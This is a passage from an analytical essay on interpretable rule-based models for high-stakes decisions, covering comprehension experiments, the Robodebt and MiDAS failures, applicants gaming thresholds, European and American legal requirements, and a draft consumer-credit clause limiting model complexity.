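One test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula priced it far too high because it doesn't compare bathrooms with bedrooms. People who could see the formula could have noticed this, but they corrected the price less than people who couldn't see it. In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and this difference disappeared. The difference returned in the fourth experiment, except among people who got a warning that the apartment was unusual.

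Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the figures on the screen distracted people from the apartment. In the first two experiments, the visible eight-input formula put the most figures on the screen and gave the worst results on ordinary apartments. The participants were not professionals and the model was not a rule list, so loan officers using one might do better. Still, a lender can cheaply copy both remedies by asking officers to record their own view first and having the software flag unusual cases.

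### Rules that teach and rules that harm

A harder test of learned logic programs is whether people can learn something from them that they could not work out alone. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, invented a chemistry problem with the same structure as the relation "grandparent". They gave the observations to 22 students who knew the logic language Prolog, and only one found the rule. The other 21 answered an average of 1.76 out of seven questions correctly. After reading the rules that the learning program Metagol had found, they averaged 5.24 out of seven on similar questions. Practice might explain some of the gain, but another 21 students who saw the rules straight away averaged 4.33, so most of it probably came from the rules.

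A later experiment found that explaining learned rules to people can help or harm their performance. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) disguised noughts and crosses as a game about capturing islands. A program learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves, and half of 58 online participants received explanations based on these rules during training. The rest saw only which moves were right. The rule for winning in two moves is short: choose a move that gives you two lines you could complete next turn and leaves your opponent none. People who received explanations of this rule did better than those who didn't (p = 0.028). The rule for three moves also has to cover the opponent's reply and the position after it, and people who received explanations of it got worse (p = 0.005).

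Ai and colleagues estimate from participants' descriptions of their own strategies that the online group could absorb about two clauses (single if-then statements) and a group of students about four. The three-move rule has seven clauses. These estimates come from one game and small groups, and three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect, so they don't justify a four-clause limit in a regulation.

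Rules can also be hard to understand for reasons other than length. In another of Muggleton and colleagues' experiments, 78 students read definitions of family relations. The definition of "great-grandparent" took eight clauses, or three with a helper concept for "parent", and the average score works out to about 6.2 out of seven. The definition of "ancestor" took only four clauses but referred to itself, and the average was about 4.2. "Ancestor" always came last, so tiredness may have contributed to the lower score. Students who could say in ordinary words what a definition meant scored higher on all four relations, so "What would you call this?" is a useful extra question.

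A language model's rating of an explanation can't replace a test with people. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) used language models to turn learned programs for finding faults in circuits into plain English. On two tasks from earlier studies, a game and a sorting method, three language models rated explanations produced this way above expert-written templates, although two of the three had also written explanations. But in a trial with 144 people, those who read the circuit explanations did no better than those who taught themselves. In an exploratory analysis, short explanations written by experts helped participants who had started well. The language models date from early 2025, and newer ones may write better explanations, but showing that would require another trial with people.

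### What change would reverse the result?

People find this question much harder than predicting an output. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) tested 340 people on a neural network that classified wines or mushrooms. Each participant got a small decision tree that imitated the network, a table of weights, or a mixture of the two.

| | Wine | Mushrooms |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted the output with the tree in view | 74.8% | 78.7% |
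| Predicted it from memory of the tree | 63.9% | 63.9% |
| Reversed it by changing one input, using the tree | 26.8% | no significant difference from weights |
| Reversed it by changing one input, using weights | 43.6% | no significant difference from the tree |

Guessing would give 50 percent on the first two rows. Trees with two levels of questions did no better than trees with three. The study excluded another 300 people who failed a simple check that they understood the explanations, so the results describe only the people who passed, about half of those who tried.

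The low score for reversing a result is partly due to the tree. It agreed with the network on 90 percent of the test cases, but its thresholds were not the network's, so someone could follow the tree perfectly and still fail to change the output. If the tree had been the model, crossing the right threshold would always have worked. This is a practical reason to use rules as the model instead of as an explanation of a black box.

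Shortening a model can introduce errors, but in *How Simple Can It Get?*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) cut a learned equation for loan default from 42 inputs to seven with almost no loss of accuracy. They did the same for online fraud, then turned each short equation into simpler forms, including a scorecard and a tally of conditions. They showed these to 36 people, mostly finance professionals and AI researchers. Between 92 and 100 percent could tell whether a given condition raised or lowered the result. The finance professionals mostly preferred a sentence listing which inputs should be high or low, and the researchers preferred points or tallies.

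These questions were too easy to reveal the most serious faults. The customer's sex has almost no influence in the fraud equation, but it is one of four conditions that must all hold before the tally flags a purchase, so the tally can never flag anyone of the other sex. The loan equation uses the interest received so far and the size of the last payment, which a lender can't know when someone applies. Anyone who reads the rules with a particular customer in mind can see both faults, and a good reading test would check whether people find them.

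### Robodebt and MiDAS

Simple rules did a lot of harm in two public systems. Officials and contractors wrote both sets of rules by hand, so these cases are evidence about readable rules but not about learned ones.

Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. It took a person's yearly income from tax office records, divided it by 26, and treated the result as their income in every fortnight unless they could prove otherwise. The law required benefits to be based on actual income in each fortnight. Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and then correctly claims a benefit of $500 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100. Her average income over the year is $1,000 a fortnight, so the scheme would wrongly calculate that she was entitled to only $50 a fortnight and owed $5,850 for the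 13 fortnights she claimed.

The scheme ran from 2015 to November 2019. According to figures in the later class action, the government claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it.

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with MiDAS, a system that issued fraud findings automatically from October 2013 to August 2015. It could spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks, so someone who had worked for half a quarter and then claimed benefits appeared to have hidden income. The system sent the claimant a questionnaire, and if she didn't answer within ten days it could find her guilty of fraud. The penalty was up to four times the disputed amount, on top of repayment. The state later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings:

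| | Findings | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Made by the system alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Made with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Robodebt's simplicity helped people discover the error. A government lawyer warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the law. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that an average could not prove a debt. Neither needed access to the code, because the rule fits in one sentence and a lawyer can compare it with the statute. If the scheme had used a neural network, critics would first have had to work out what it was doing.

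But the scheme continued even though people knew the rule. An appeal against Carney's rulings would have brought the question before a higher body, but the department didn't appeal and kept using averages in other cases. The letters didn't clearly explain the averaging, and people had to find payslips that were several years old. The scheme ended only when the government faced a court case it expected to lose. The government then refunded the money and agreed to a settlement with A$112 million in compensation, and added A$475 million in 2025.

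Readability helped even less in Michigan, because the agency often didn't tell claimants in its notices what they had supposedly done. Claimants and a union sued in April 2015, and the automatic findings stopped that August. The state refunded about $21 million, and in 2022 it agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a separate lawsuit.

One test case, a person who works for half the period and then claims benefits, would have exposed the error in both systems. Such a rule protects people only if the notice also shows the rule and the facts used, and someone has the power to suspend the rule for everyone once a single appeal proves it wrong.

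### Applicants who know the thresholds

Publishing a rule also tells people how to get around it. The clearest evidence comes from Colombia, which used a points table to decide which households were poor enough for social programmes. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) found that after local officials learned the formula in the late 1990s, an unusual number of households scored just within the limit. The pattern was stronger where local elections were close, which suggests that officials were altering the answers to win votes. Secrecy had worked until then, but it is hard to keep a formula secret from the people who fill in the forms.

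Applicants also change their behaviour to suit a rule when that is easy. In a field experiment in Kenya, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight paid people according to how an algorithm classified their phone use, and people who knew the rule changed how they used their phones. The researchers also trained a rule that gave less weight to behaviour that was easy to fake, and it performed better than the first rule once people knew how they were being classified.

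The rule should encourage some of this behaviour. An applicant who owes $6,500 on a limit of $10,000 fails the 60 percent condition in line 1 of the loan rules. She can pay off $500, which makes her a slightly safer borrower. She can also ask her card company to raise the limit to $11,000, which brings her to 59 percent without reducing her debt. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019) analysed this choice mathematically in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* and showed that the design of a rule can determine whether people put their effort into improving or into only appearing to improve.

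A rule's author can therefore ask, for each threshold, how an applicant could most easily cross it and whether doing so would lower the risk. Here, comparing debt with income would close the loophole. After publication, the lender should check whether the default rate has risen among applicants who only just pass.

### Signs that a readable model is not readable

A model with hundreds of rules is rarely readable as a whole, but the number of rules a person must consult for one decision matters most. UniProt has tens of thousands of rules, but a biologist can open the one that produced a particular label. In a rule list, by contrast, the hundredth rule applies only if the first 99 did not. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) notes that finding a minimal set of facts that explains a list's answer is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large list. It also notes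 that a path through a decision tree can contain many conditions that made no difference to the result, so even a correct printout of the path can mislead an applicant.

Inputs that nobody can define are another sign. One dataset used by Lumadjeng and colleagues describes card payments with numbers that a statistical procedure made by combining the original facts, which the data's owner kept confidential. Anyone could add up a scorecard built on these numbers, but a customer couldn't dispute that "component 14 is low". A simple check is to give a reader one case file and ask her to define each input and find its value.

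Reviewers who never overrule the model may not be reading it. The share of overruled cases isn't enough to tell, because a good model needs few corrections and overruling it can make results worse. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' study, participants made their estimates of ordinary apartments worse by departing from the model's advice. An auditor can add files with known errors to the normal workload. A reviewer who catches half of such errors has only a 3 percent chance of missing five in a row, so someone who misses all five is probably approving whatever the model recommends.

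## What present law requires of high-stakes models

Most laws on high-stakes models require an organisation to tell people something about the decision but let it use any model. A few rules go further and either require it to justify using a complex model or forbid a particular kind of model.

| Demand | Rule | Operative words | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | French administrative code | the decision must state "explicitly" that an algorithm produced it | French public authorities |
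| Explanation | General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 15 | "meaningful information about the logic involved" | organisations that let a computer alone make important decisions about people |
| Explanation | EU AI Act, Article 86 | "clear and meaningful explanations" | organisations that base such decisions on a high-risk AI system |
| Justified complexity | European Central Bank's guide to internal models | "performance justifies their complexity" | large euro-area banks that use their own models to set their capital |
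| Ban | French Constitutional Council, decision 2018-765 DC | no unchecked algorithm that can revise "the rules it applies" | French public authorities, when an algorithm decides alone |

American lenders' duty to give reasons for a refusal is another explanation rule, and the filing of insurance rates is a form of disclosure.

### France's ban on algorithms that rewrite their rules

In 2018 the French parliament passed a bill that let public authorities make more decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. Senators challenged it before the Constitutional Council, which can review bills before they become law. They argued that a self-learning algorithm could change its rules after officials had approved it, so the authority would not know which rules it had applied to a citizen and could not have published them in advance.

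In the Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC* (2018), the Council upheld this part of the bill because of its safeguards. An algorithm may decide alone only on three conditions:

1. The decision states that an algorithm produced it, and the authority describes the algorithm's main features to anyone affected who asks. If the authority can't explain how the algorithm works without revealing certain protected secrets, it can't use the algorithm in this way.
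2. The citizen can appeal to the authority, which must then decide without relying on the algorithm alone. A judge can also demand details of the algorithm.
3. The algorithm doesn't use sensitive data, such as health, ethnic origin or political opinions.

These conditions can exclude even very simple models. The protected secrets include methods of detecting offences, so a tax office could not impose fraud penalties solely on the basis of a secret three-line rule. A points table that used a claimant's medical condition could not be the sole basis for a decision either.

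In paragraph 71, the Council bans using an algorithm as the sole basis of a decision if the algorithm can revise its own rules without the authority's "control and validation". The reason is that the authority must have enough control over the algorithm and its changes to explain to each person, "in detail and in an intelligible form", how the algorithm handled their case.

The ban is therefore about losing control of a model, and using a readable model can still break it. Suppose a benefits office relearns a short rule list every night from its latest decisions and applies the new list each morning without checking it. This breaks the ban even though anyone can read the list. The office could comply by having an official approve each new version. An office that uses a neural network nobody can read also complies if it has tested and approved the network and frozen its weights.

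### Could a frozen black box pass?

The second office must still explain each decision in detail, and the Council did not discuss whether a frozen black-box model could meet that duty. The office can keep the exact version it used, rerun the case, and show the claimant which changes to her file would have altered the result. It can also add a post-hoc explanation from a method such as SHAP.

But the office would have trouble with the Council's assumption that an algorithm would apply "rules and criteria defined in advance" by the authority, since approving millions of trained weights is an unusual way to define rules. A French decree of 2017 also lets citizens ask for the algorithm's parameters and, where relevant, their weights, as applied to their own case. The office could answer in half a page for a scorecard, but for a large network it could give an intelligible answer only by leaving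 out most of the calculation. A frozen black box would probably fail this requirement unless a court accepted such a summary as detailed enough.

The Council's ruling covers only decisions based on an algorithm alone, so an authority could avoid the ban by having an official decide with the algorithm's advice. The 2017 decree would still apply, because it also covers decisions based partly on an algorithm. A claimant who asked could learn the algorithm's parameters and how, and how much, it contributed to the decision in her case. If the official approves whatever the algorithm recommends, she could argue that the decision is still based on the algorithm alone, but she would need evidence of how the official makes decisions.

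### A refused phone contract

The main EU ruling on explanations arose from a case in which an Austrian phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in the court papers. The company refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. When she asked why, the agency said it had given certain social and demographic facts "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good.

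The GDPR restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone. An organisation can make them only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself count as such a decision, even when another company uses the score to make the final choice. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated decisions* explains that this applies if the other company "draws strongly" on the score.

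In the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the judges held that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The ruling settles several practical questions:

- A complex calculation doesn't excuse the organisation from explaining it.
- Sending a complex formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed list of every step, because the person has to be able to understand the answer.
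- It may be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.
- An organisation that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to the regulator or the court, which decides how much the customer may see. Austria can't keep its law that normally let companies refuse.

An expert appointed by the court in Vienna had wanted CK to receive much more, including the formula, her value on each factor, the ranges within which different inputs get the same value, and other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the agency's account. The Court of Justice did not adopt this list, and cited official guidelines under which an organisation need not always disclose the full algorithm.

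The applicant in the scorecard example scored 512 points and needed 554. Under the ruling, sending her the formula that turns weights of evidence into points would probably not be enough. The lender could instead tell her that she would have passed with card debt below 30 percent of her limit. A lender with a black-box model can give the same kind of answer by changing the debt figure and running the model again. The result is exact for that model, but each run tests only one change, and she can't repeat the test herself.

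*Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR* (Douglas, 2025) argues that post-hoc explanations are too unreliable to support an appeal, so the right to an explanation works only with interpretable models. This objection is strong against approximate explanations but weaker against rerunning the model. The ruling makes a readable model the easier way to comply, but it doesn't require one.

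### Which rules count as AI

The AI Act applies to a system that runs on a machine and "infers" from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The act's preamble excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons". Whether a rule counts as AI therefore depends more on who or what produced it than on how it looks:

| Model | AI system? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
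| A lender's hand-written ban on recent bankrupts | no | people alone defined the rule |
| French housing benefit rules written in Catala | no | people alone defined the rules |
| A rule list learned by CORELS and run by software | probably yes | an algorithm inferred the rules from data |
| A scorecard based on logistic regression | unclear | it learns from data, but by a simple and long-established method |
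| The 2HELPS2B seizure score on a printed card | no | a person adds up the points |

The doubt about whether the act covers scorecards affects most consumer lending. Guidelines from the European Commission in February 2025 put some uses of regression outside the act's definition of an AI system, but that November Singh and colleagues found "no clarity yet" on whether logistic regression counts. A bank that replaced its black box with a learned rule list would probably still have to comply with the act, while one that switched to a scorecard might not.

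Most of the act's duties concern high-risk systems. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, decide on public benefits, select job applicants, or set prices for life and health insurance. Car and home insurance are not on the list. The developer of a high-risk system must make it transparent enough for its users to interpret the output, but can choose any type of model.

Under Article 86, the organisation that uses the system must explain the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision, even when a person makes the final decision. If a loan officer refuses a borderline applicant partly because of a model's score, the applicant could ask about the model under Article 86, but her right under the GDPR might not apply because the decision was not fully automated.

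### When the AI Act's duties begin

The EU has postponed the rules on high-risk systems. According to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and set these dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

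Cooley also lists a deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. In the original act, that deadline applied to systems already on the market.

The start date of the right to an explanation, set out in Article 86, is less clear. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the delay as covering sections 1 to 3 of the act's third chapter. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so its original date of 2 August 2026 may still stand. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the provisions that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed, so a refused applicant probably can't rely on it before December 2027.

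Even then, a system that was on the market before the deadline is exempt until its design changes significantly. A lender could therefore keep using an old black box for years without following these rules, while a competitor that introduced a new rule list would have to comply at once. Both would still have to answer requests under the GDPR.

### Banks that must justify complexity

The European Central Bank (ECB) asks the large banks it supervises directly to justify the complexity of the models they build to calculate how much capital they must hold. Announcing a revised guide to these internal models in July 2025, the ECB (2025) said that a new section on machine learning aimed to ensure that such models are "adequately explainable" and that "their performance justifies their complexity". The guide sets out how the ECB interprets existing banking law. Banks have reason to follow it because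 they need the ECB's permission to use internal models.

iason's *Argo Collection* (2025), a summary by a risk consultancy, describes the guide's idea of machine learning as models with many parameters, highly curved relationships or a need for large amounts of data. A short learned rule list or an ordinary scorecard would probably fall outside that description. For other models, the bank has several duties:

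- It must give an economic reason for the model's structure and inputs, and weigh any added complexity against the improvement in performance.
- Staff who did not build the model must challenge that judgement and test the model on later data.
- A switch from a mainly traditional model to machine learning normally counts as a material change, which needs the ECB's permission.
- If a model updates itself, the bank must justify this, monitor the updates and prevent any material change from taking effect automatically. A series of small updates can add up to a material change.

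The ECB thus allows models to revise themselves somewhat under supervision, but banks rarely seem to want this. None of the 13 banks that Singh and colleagues describe lets a model keep learning after deployment.

To weigh complexity against performance, a bank has to measure the performance gap, but iason mentions no threshold, so the bank and its supervisors have to judge each case. On the LendingClub loans, boosted trees raised the AUC by less than half a point, and a bank would struggle to justify hundreds of trees with so small a gain. A gain of three to five points, as in some other credit studies, would be a much stronger justification. The simpler model also has to be a good one, because a bank could make almost any complexity look worthwhile by comparing its black box with a carelessly built scorecard.

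The ECB updated the guide in June 2026 but kept this test and the expectations for machine learning. Management Solutions' *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)* (2026) reports that the new version removes a passage on credit conversion factors, which estimate how much of an unused credit line a borrower will draw before defaulting. A separate reform has sped up approvals. Since 1 October 2026, banks have been able to apply a material change to a credit risk model shortly after submitting a complete application, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB streamlines how it supervises banks' internal models* (2026).

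### American guidance and the origin of a rule

American bank regulators ask for less. The Federal Reserve issued its *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) jointly with two other agencies in April 2026, replacing guidance from 2011. The new guidance "does not set forth enforceable standards", and regulators will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

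The guidance excludes "deterministic rule-based processes", but only where no statistical, economic or financial theory underlies their design or use. Two identical rules can therefore be treated differently. Suppose two banks refuse anyone whose debts exceed 45 percent of their income. The exclusion probably applies if a manager at one bank chose that figure from experience, but it does not apply if an algorithm at the other derived it from repayment records, because statistical theory then underlies the rule. The guidance therefore covers most learned rule lists. It may not cover the smallest models, since it defines a model as a "complex quantitative method", and a single threshold or a table with four rows may not be complex enough.

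The guidance treats complexity in the models it covers as a source of risk that calls for more careful testing. It suggests measures of interpretability or comparisons with other models when the theory behind a model is hard to evaluate. A bank that follows this advice can still use a black box. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are changing too quickly.

### Rules that name a type of model

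Some rules specify a type of model, but not a learned model that people can read. ICH M7, the guideline on impurities in medicines, comes close. It calls for both expert rules and a statistical model, but the expert rules are mostly hand-written and the statistical model can be a black box.

EU banking law goes further and supplies the model. Banks without permission to use their own models follow the standardised approach, in which the law sets a percentage for each type of loan. Many loans to individuals count at 75 percent, so a €10,000 loan counts as €7,500, and the basic 8 percent capital requirement comes to €600. The ECB reports that in June 2024 this approach produced about 40 percent of the risk-weighted credit exposure of the banks it supervises directly. The law therefore requires these banks to use rules that anyone can read and check, but the rules are hand-written, with percentages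 chosen by officials and legislators.

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act lets a lender score applicants by age if its system is "empirically derived" and "demonstrably and statistically sound", and doesn't count old age against anyone. This requires the system to be learned from data, but not to be readable. A scorecard or a black box that learned from repayment records to deduct points from every 25-year-old could qualify, while a hand-written rule making the same deduction would not.

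## Drafting a requirement for symbolic models and estimating its cost

A legislature that wanted more than today's duties to explain and justify models could choose among three rules, in order of force:

1. A reporting duty: an organisation may use a black box if it also publishes how accurate the best interpretable model is.
2. A conditional ban: an organisation may not use a black box if an interpretable model is equally accurate.
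3. An outright requirement: an organisation must use a symbolic model, however much accuracy it loses.

Rudin proposed the reporting duty and the conditional ban in her paper against explaining black boxes. She expects even the reporting duty to change behaviour, because an organisation would have to try readable models and would risk criticism if it built them carelessly. *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, her statement for the US Senate, repeats the proposal for a conditional ban, applying it to predictions of uncertain outcomes from tabular data. She wants the ban to cover at least bail, parole, home loans and many healthcare decisions, with exceptions for models that are always right and for results that people can easily check.

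"Interpretable" is a much wider term here than "symbolic". Rudin counts additive models as interpretable, along with a neural network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of typical examples. In an article from Duke Law School (2026), interpretable systems are those that set out the factors and weights behind a prediction. A regression with 500 inputs meets that description. A lender could therefore comply with a conditional ban by using a model that no applicant could work through by hand.

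### Rudin's case

If it works as written, the conditional ban doesn't reduce accuracy, because it applies only where a readable model does equally well. Rudin argues that this is common when outcomes are noisy, and the benchmarks partly confirm it. She also argues that the usual comparisons underrate readable models. She once helped to predict failures in New York's electricity grid from records that went back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent. But because the team could read its models, it found errors in the data and false assumptions about how it arose, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. A benchmark that gives every model the same finished table can't measure this gain. But a black box trained on the corrected table would also benefit, so the example supports building a readable model more than deploying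 one.

Her other main argument concerns incentives. A company that sells risk scores makes money by keeping its model secret. Customers could easily reverse-engineer a very short model, so the company has a reason to make it complicated. The company also loses nothing if a wrong score makes a prisoner serve extra years. Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum for models that then become public. She concedes that too broad a ban could drive companies out of fields where machine learning would help.

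*The Right to a Glass Box* (Garrett and Rudin, 2024) proposes a stronger version for criminal cases, in which the government would have to justify any model that lawyers, judges and jurors can't fully understand. One of its examples is software that New York City's medical examiner used to analyse DNA mixtures. A federal judge ordered the office to disclose the code, doubts about its accuracy emerged, and the software went out of use. A Pennsylvania court refused to let independent scientists review similar software, partly because nobody could sell it if it were free. Both cases support disclosing code more directly than they support requiring short models.

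A workable rule has to define "equally accurate" with a number for how much accuracy people should give up to get a model they can read. Rudin told the senators that the 2HELPS2B seizure score is as accurate as any black box that could be built from the same data. But in her own tests with Ustun, a longer regression ranked patients slightly better than the score's six-item table. Read strictly, the ban would not have protected 2HELPS2B, even though it is one of the best examples for the ban.

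### The case for audits

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, argue that a regulator can often do better by auditing complex models than by banning them. Their argument is a game between a regulator and a lender:

1. The two want somewhat different credit scores. The regulator may worry more about a recession, for example.
2. The lender can build a model that is too complex for the regulator to read. The regulator sees only a summary, which is a linear regression of the model's scores on a few inputs.
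3. The regulator either allows only models simple enough to read completely, or allows any model and dictates what the summary must show.
4. The lender builds the model it likes best within those limits.

A regulator that allows only simple models controls the whole score, but the score leaves out useful information. If the regulator instead audits a summary of the model, the lender complies on the inputs in the summary and uses the other inputs however it likes.

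Suppose the only inputs are past default and whether the applicant has a home equity line of credit. Half of applicants have one, whether or not they have defaulted before. In the lender's data, people with a line are 4 percentage points more likely to repay. The regulator expects them to be less likely to repay in a recession and wants the line to lower the score by 4 points.

| Regulator's policy | Distance from the score the regulator wants |
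|---|---|
| The model may use only past default | 2 points |
| Any model, with an audit of past default | 4 points |
| Any model, with an audit of the home equity line | 0 points |

The simple model beats an audit that looks at the wrong input and loses to one that looks at the right input. In general, the audit is better for the regulator when

average of (f − f\* − a)² < average of (f\* − s)²,

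where f is the score the lender wants, f\* is the score the regulator wants, a is the closest match to their difference that the audited inputs allow, and s is the closest match to f\* that a simple model allows. A simple model is therefore best when it loses little accuracy, or when the two sides disagree strongly about something the audit can't detect. If they differ only in which customers they care about most, the regulator doesn't need to restrict a flexible model at all, because the best prediction for each customer is the same for both. In a 2024 revision, Blattner and colleagues stress that the case against simple models depends on complex ones performing sufficiently better.

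The proof assumes that the regulator knows the data as well as the lender and knows where their aims differ. It also gives no value to an applicant's ability to check the decision to refuse her. A targeted audit tests for one known problem. Someone who reads a short rule list may notice a problem that nobody had in mind, although experiments show that readers often miss such problems.

### What "simple" meant in the lending test

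Blattner and colleagues tested the theory on the credit files of about 300,000 people who had opened a credit card in 2012. They trained boosted trees on over 200,000 files, with 518 inputs, and approved anyone whose predicted chance of repayment was at least 85 percent. In this test, the regulator wanted minority applicants approved about as often as others. The targeted audit covered the inputs that best predicted minority status, and the general audit covered those that best predicted repayment.

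| Model | Approval gap (percentage points) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no audit | 4.55 | 0.0934 |
| Simple, with the lender's weights | 1.79 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, with the regulator's weights | 1.00 | 0.1142 |
| Complex, general audit | 0.87 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted audit | 0.04 | 0.1031 |

According to the paper's introduction, the simple model reduced the gap by only 1.0 points, but these detailed results show reductions of 2.8 points with the lender's weights and 3.6 with the regulator's. The simple model's main weakness was its accuracy. In a second test, about recession risk, it accepted 63.2 percent of the people who later defaulted in normal times, while the complex model accepted 53.4 percent. The simple model also accepted slightly fewer of those who repaid.

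A defender of sparse rules would reply that this was a poor simple model. It was a plain linear regression, with no bins or combinations of inputs, on five inputs that an automatic procedure had picked from the 518. When the same procedure picked five inputs for the general audit, two of them recorded almost the same thing, that no collection agency had pursued the borrower. A regression on a single input, a commercial credit score, had an error of 0.1031, so it predicted better than the five-input model and as well as the complex model after the targeted audit. This shows that the five-input model set a low standard for simple models, although the score may itself come from a black box and Blattner and colleagues don't report its approval gap.

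The defender can also point out that a logistic regression on all 518 inputs had an AUC of 0.863, against 0.867 for the boosted trees. Curves and combinations of inputs therefore added almost nothing, and nearly all of the simple model's loss came from leaving out inputs. Nobody can read a regression with 518 inputs, so the open question is how close a scorecard with ten or twenty well-chosen inputs would come to the boosted trees. Blattner and colleagues repeated their test with ten and twenty inputs and still found the complex models better, but their simple models were again plain regressions. On the LendingClub loans, an additive model hardly improved after its tenth input.

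This reply is convincing about accuracy but less so about fairness. The targeted audit almost closed the approval gap, which a short model doesn't do by itself. In an interview for the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*, the marketing researcher Walter Zhang warns that a simple rule can discriminate more than a complex model because it makes cruder distinctions. A regulator that cares about the approval gap should audit scorecards for it too.

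The lending test is mainly an argument against an outright requirement. Under a conditional ban, this lender could have kept its boosted trees because the five-input model was clearly less accurate.

### The price of a one-sentence rule

*Optimal Comprehensible Targeting* (Zhang, 2025) estimates how much a company would lose if it had to make decisions by a rule that an employee could say in one sentence. The data come from a retailer, mostly of electronics, that mailed a $10 coupon to a random half of 176,961 households before December 2003. Because the mailing was random, Zhang could estimate how much any other way of choosing customers would have earned.

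His algorithm finds the single condition that earns the most, then repeatedly adds the best next condition, joining it with "and", "or" or "one but not both". Under the three-clause rule, customers get a coupon if they either bought many items at Christmas in the past two years and did not spend heavily in spring, or spent little during the previous year's holiday promotion.

| Who gets the coupon | Expected profit per customer |
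|---|---|
| Everyone | $2.42 |
| Customers who fit a rule simplified from a black box | $2.59 |
| Customers who fit a rule learned directly from the data | $2.80 |
| Customers chosen by the best black box, a neural network | $3.03 |

The directly learned rule earns 23 cents less per customer than the black box, or 7.5 percent of the profit. Compared with mailing everyone, the black box earns 61 cents more per customer and the rule earns 38 cents more, so the rule gives up over a third of the benefit of choosing whom to mail. But for rules with about three or more clauses, the difference from the black box was not statistically significant, so the true cost could be close to zero.

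Learning the rule directly worked better than simplifying the black box because a simplified copy inherits the black box's mistakes. This advantage is probably smaller than the 21-cent difference, because Zhang trained the black box on 40 percent of the customers and simplified it with another 40 percent, while the direct method could use all 80 percent.

The coupon study is weak evidence about loans or bail. A wrong decision wastes a 37-cent letter or loses a small sale, and nobody needs to appeal against it. Only 3.6 percent of the customers bought anything that December, so a few purchases determine which method looks best, and Zhang also excluded everyone who had spent more than $800. The retailer also has to predict how a coupon changes a customer's behaviour, whereas a lender has to predict whether a borrower will repay. The study is more useful as a method, since a regulator could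 estimate the loss from a size limit in the same way in any field with suitable data.

Zhang also compares the cost of obeying the law with the cost of breaking it. With 10 million customers, using a readable rule would cost the retailer $2.3 million a month. If the fine for using a black box were $20 million and one violator in ten paid it, breaking the law would cost an average of $2 million. The retailer would save money by ignoring the law unless the chance of a fine were above 11.5 percent.

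### A draft clause

The following draft is for consumer credit. Its numbers are only starting points.

1. Decisions covered: the clause applies to every model that helps to decide whether a consumer gets a loan, how large it is or what it costs.
2. Permitted models: the lender must use a rule list, a decision tree, a points table or a short formula.
3. Size limit: the model and all the policy rules around it may have at most 12 inputs and 50 lines. A line is one row of a points table or one rule with up to three conditions.
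4. Accuracy tolerance: a lender may use another model only if it shows that the best permitted model would cost over $25 more per application in defaults and lost good borrowers.
5. Comparison: an independent tester compares the models before deployment, on recent loans that none of their builders has seen.
6. Exemptions: a black box may turn raw data into named facts that the applicant can check. A lender with fewer than 5,000 applications a year may use a table that the regulator publishes.
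7. Review date: permission to use another model ends after three years unless the lender passes a new comparison.

With a tolerance of zero, this is close to Rudin's conditional ban. Without the fourth item it is an outright requirement.

### Evasions and checks

The draft covers the price and size of a loan because a lender could avoid a rule about refusals alone by approving nearly everyone and letting a black-box model set prices that drive unwanted applicants away. It also covers any model that helps to decide, because the lender might say that a loan officer makes the decision and the model only advises. An auditor can check which models are involved by following a sample of applications from form to outcome and listing every program that handled them.

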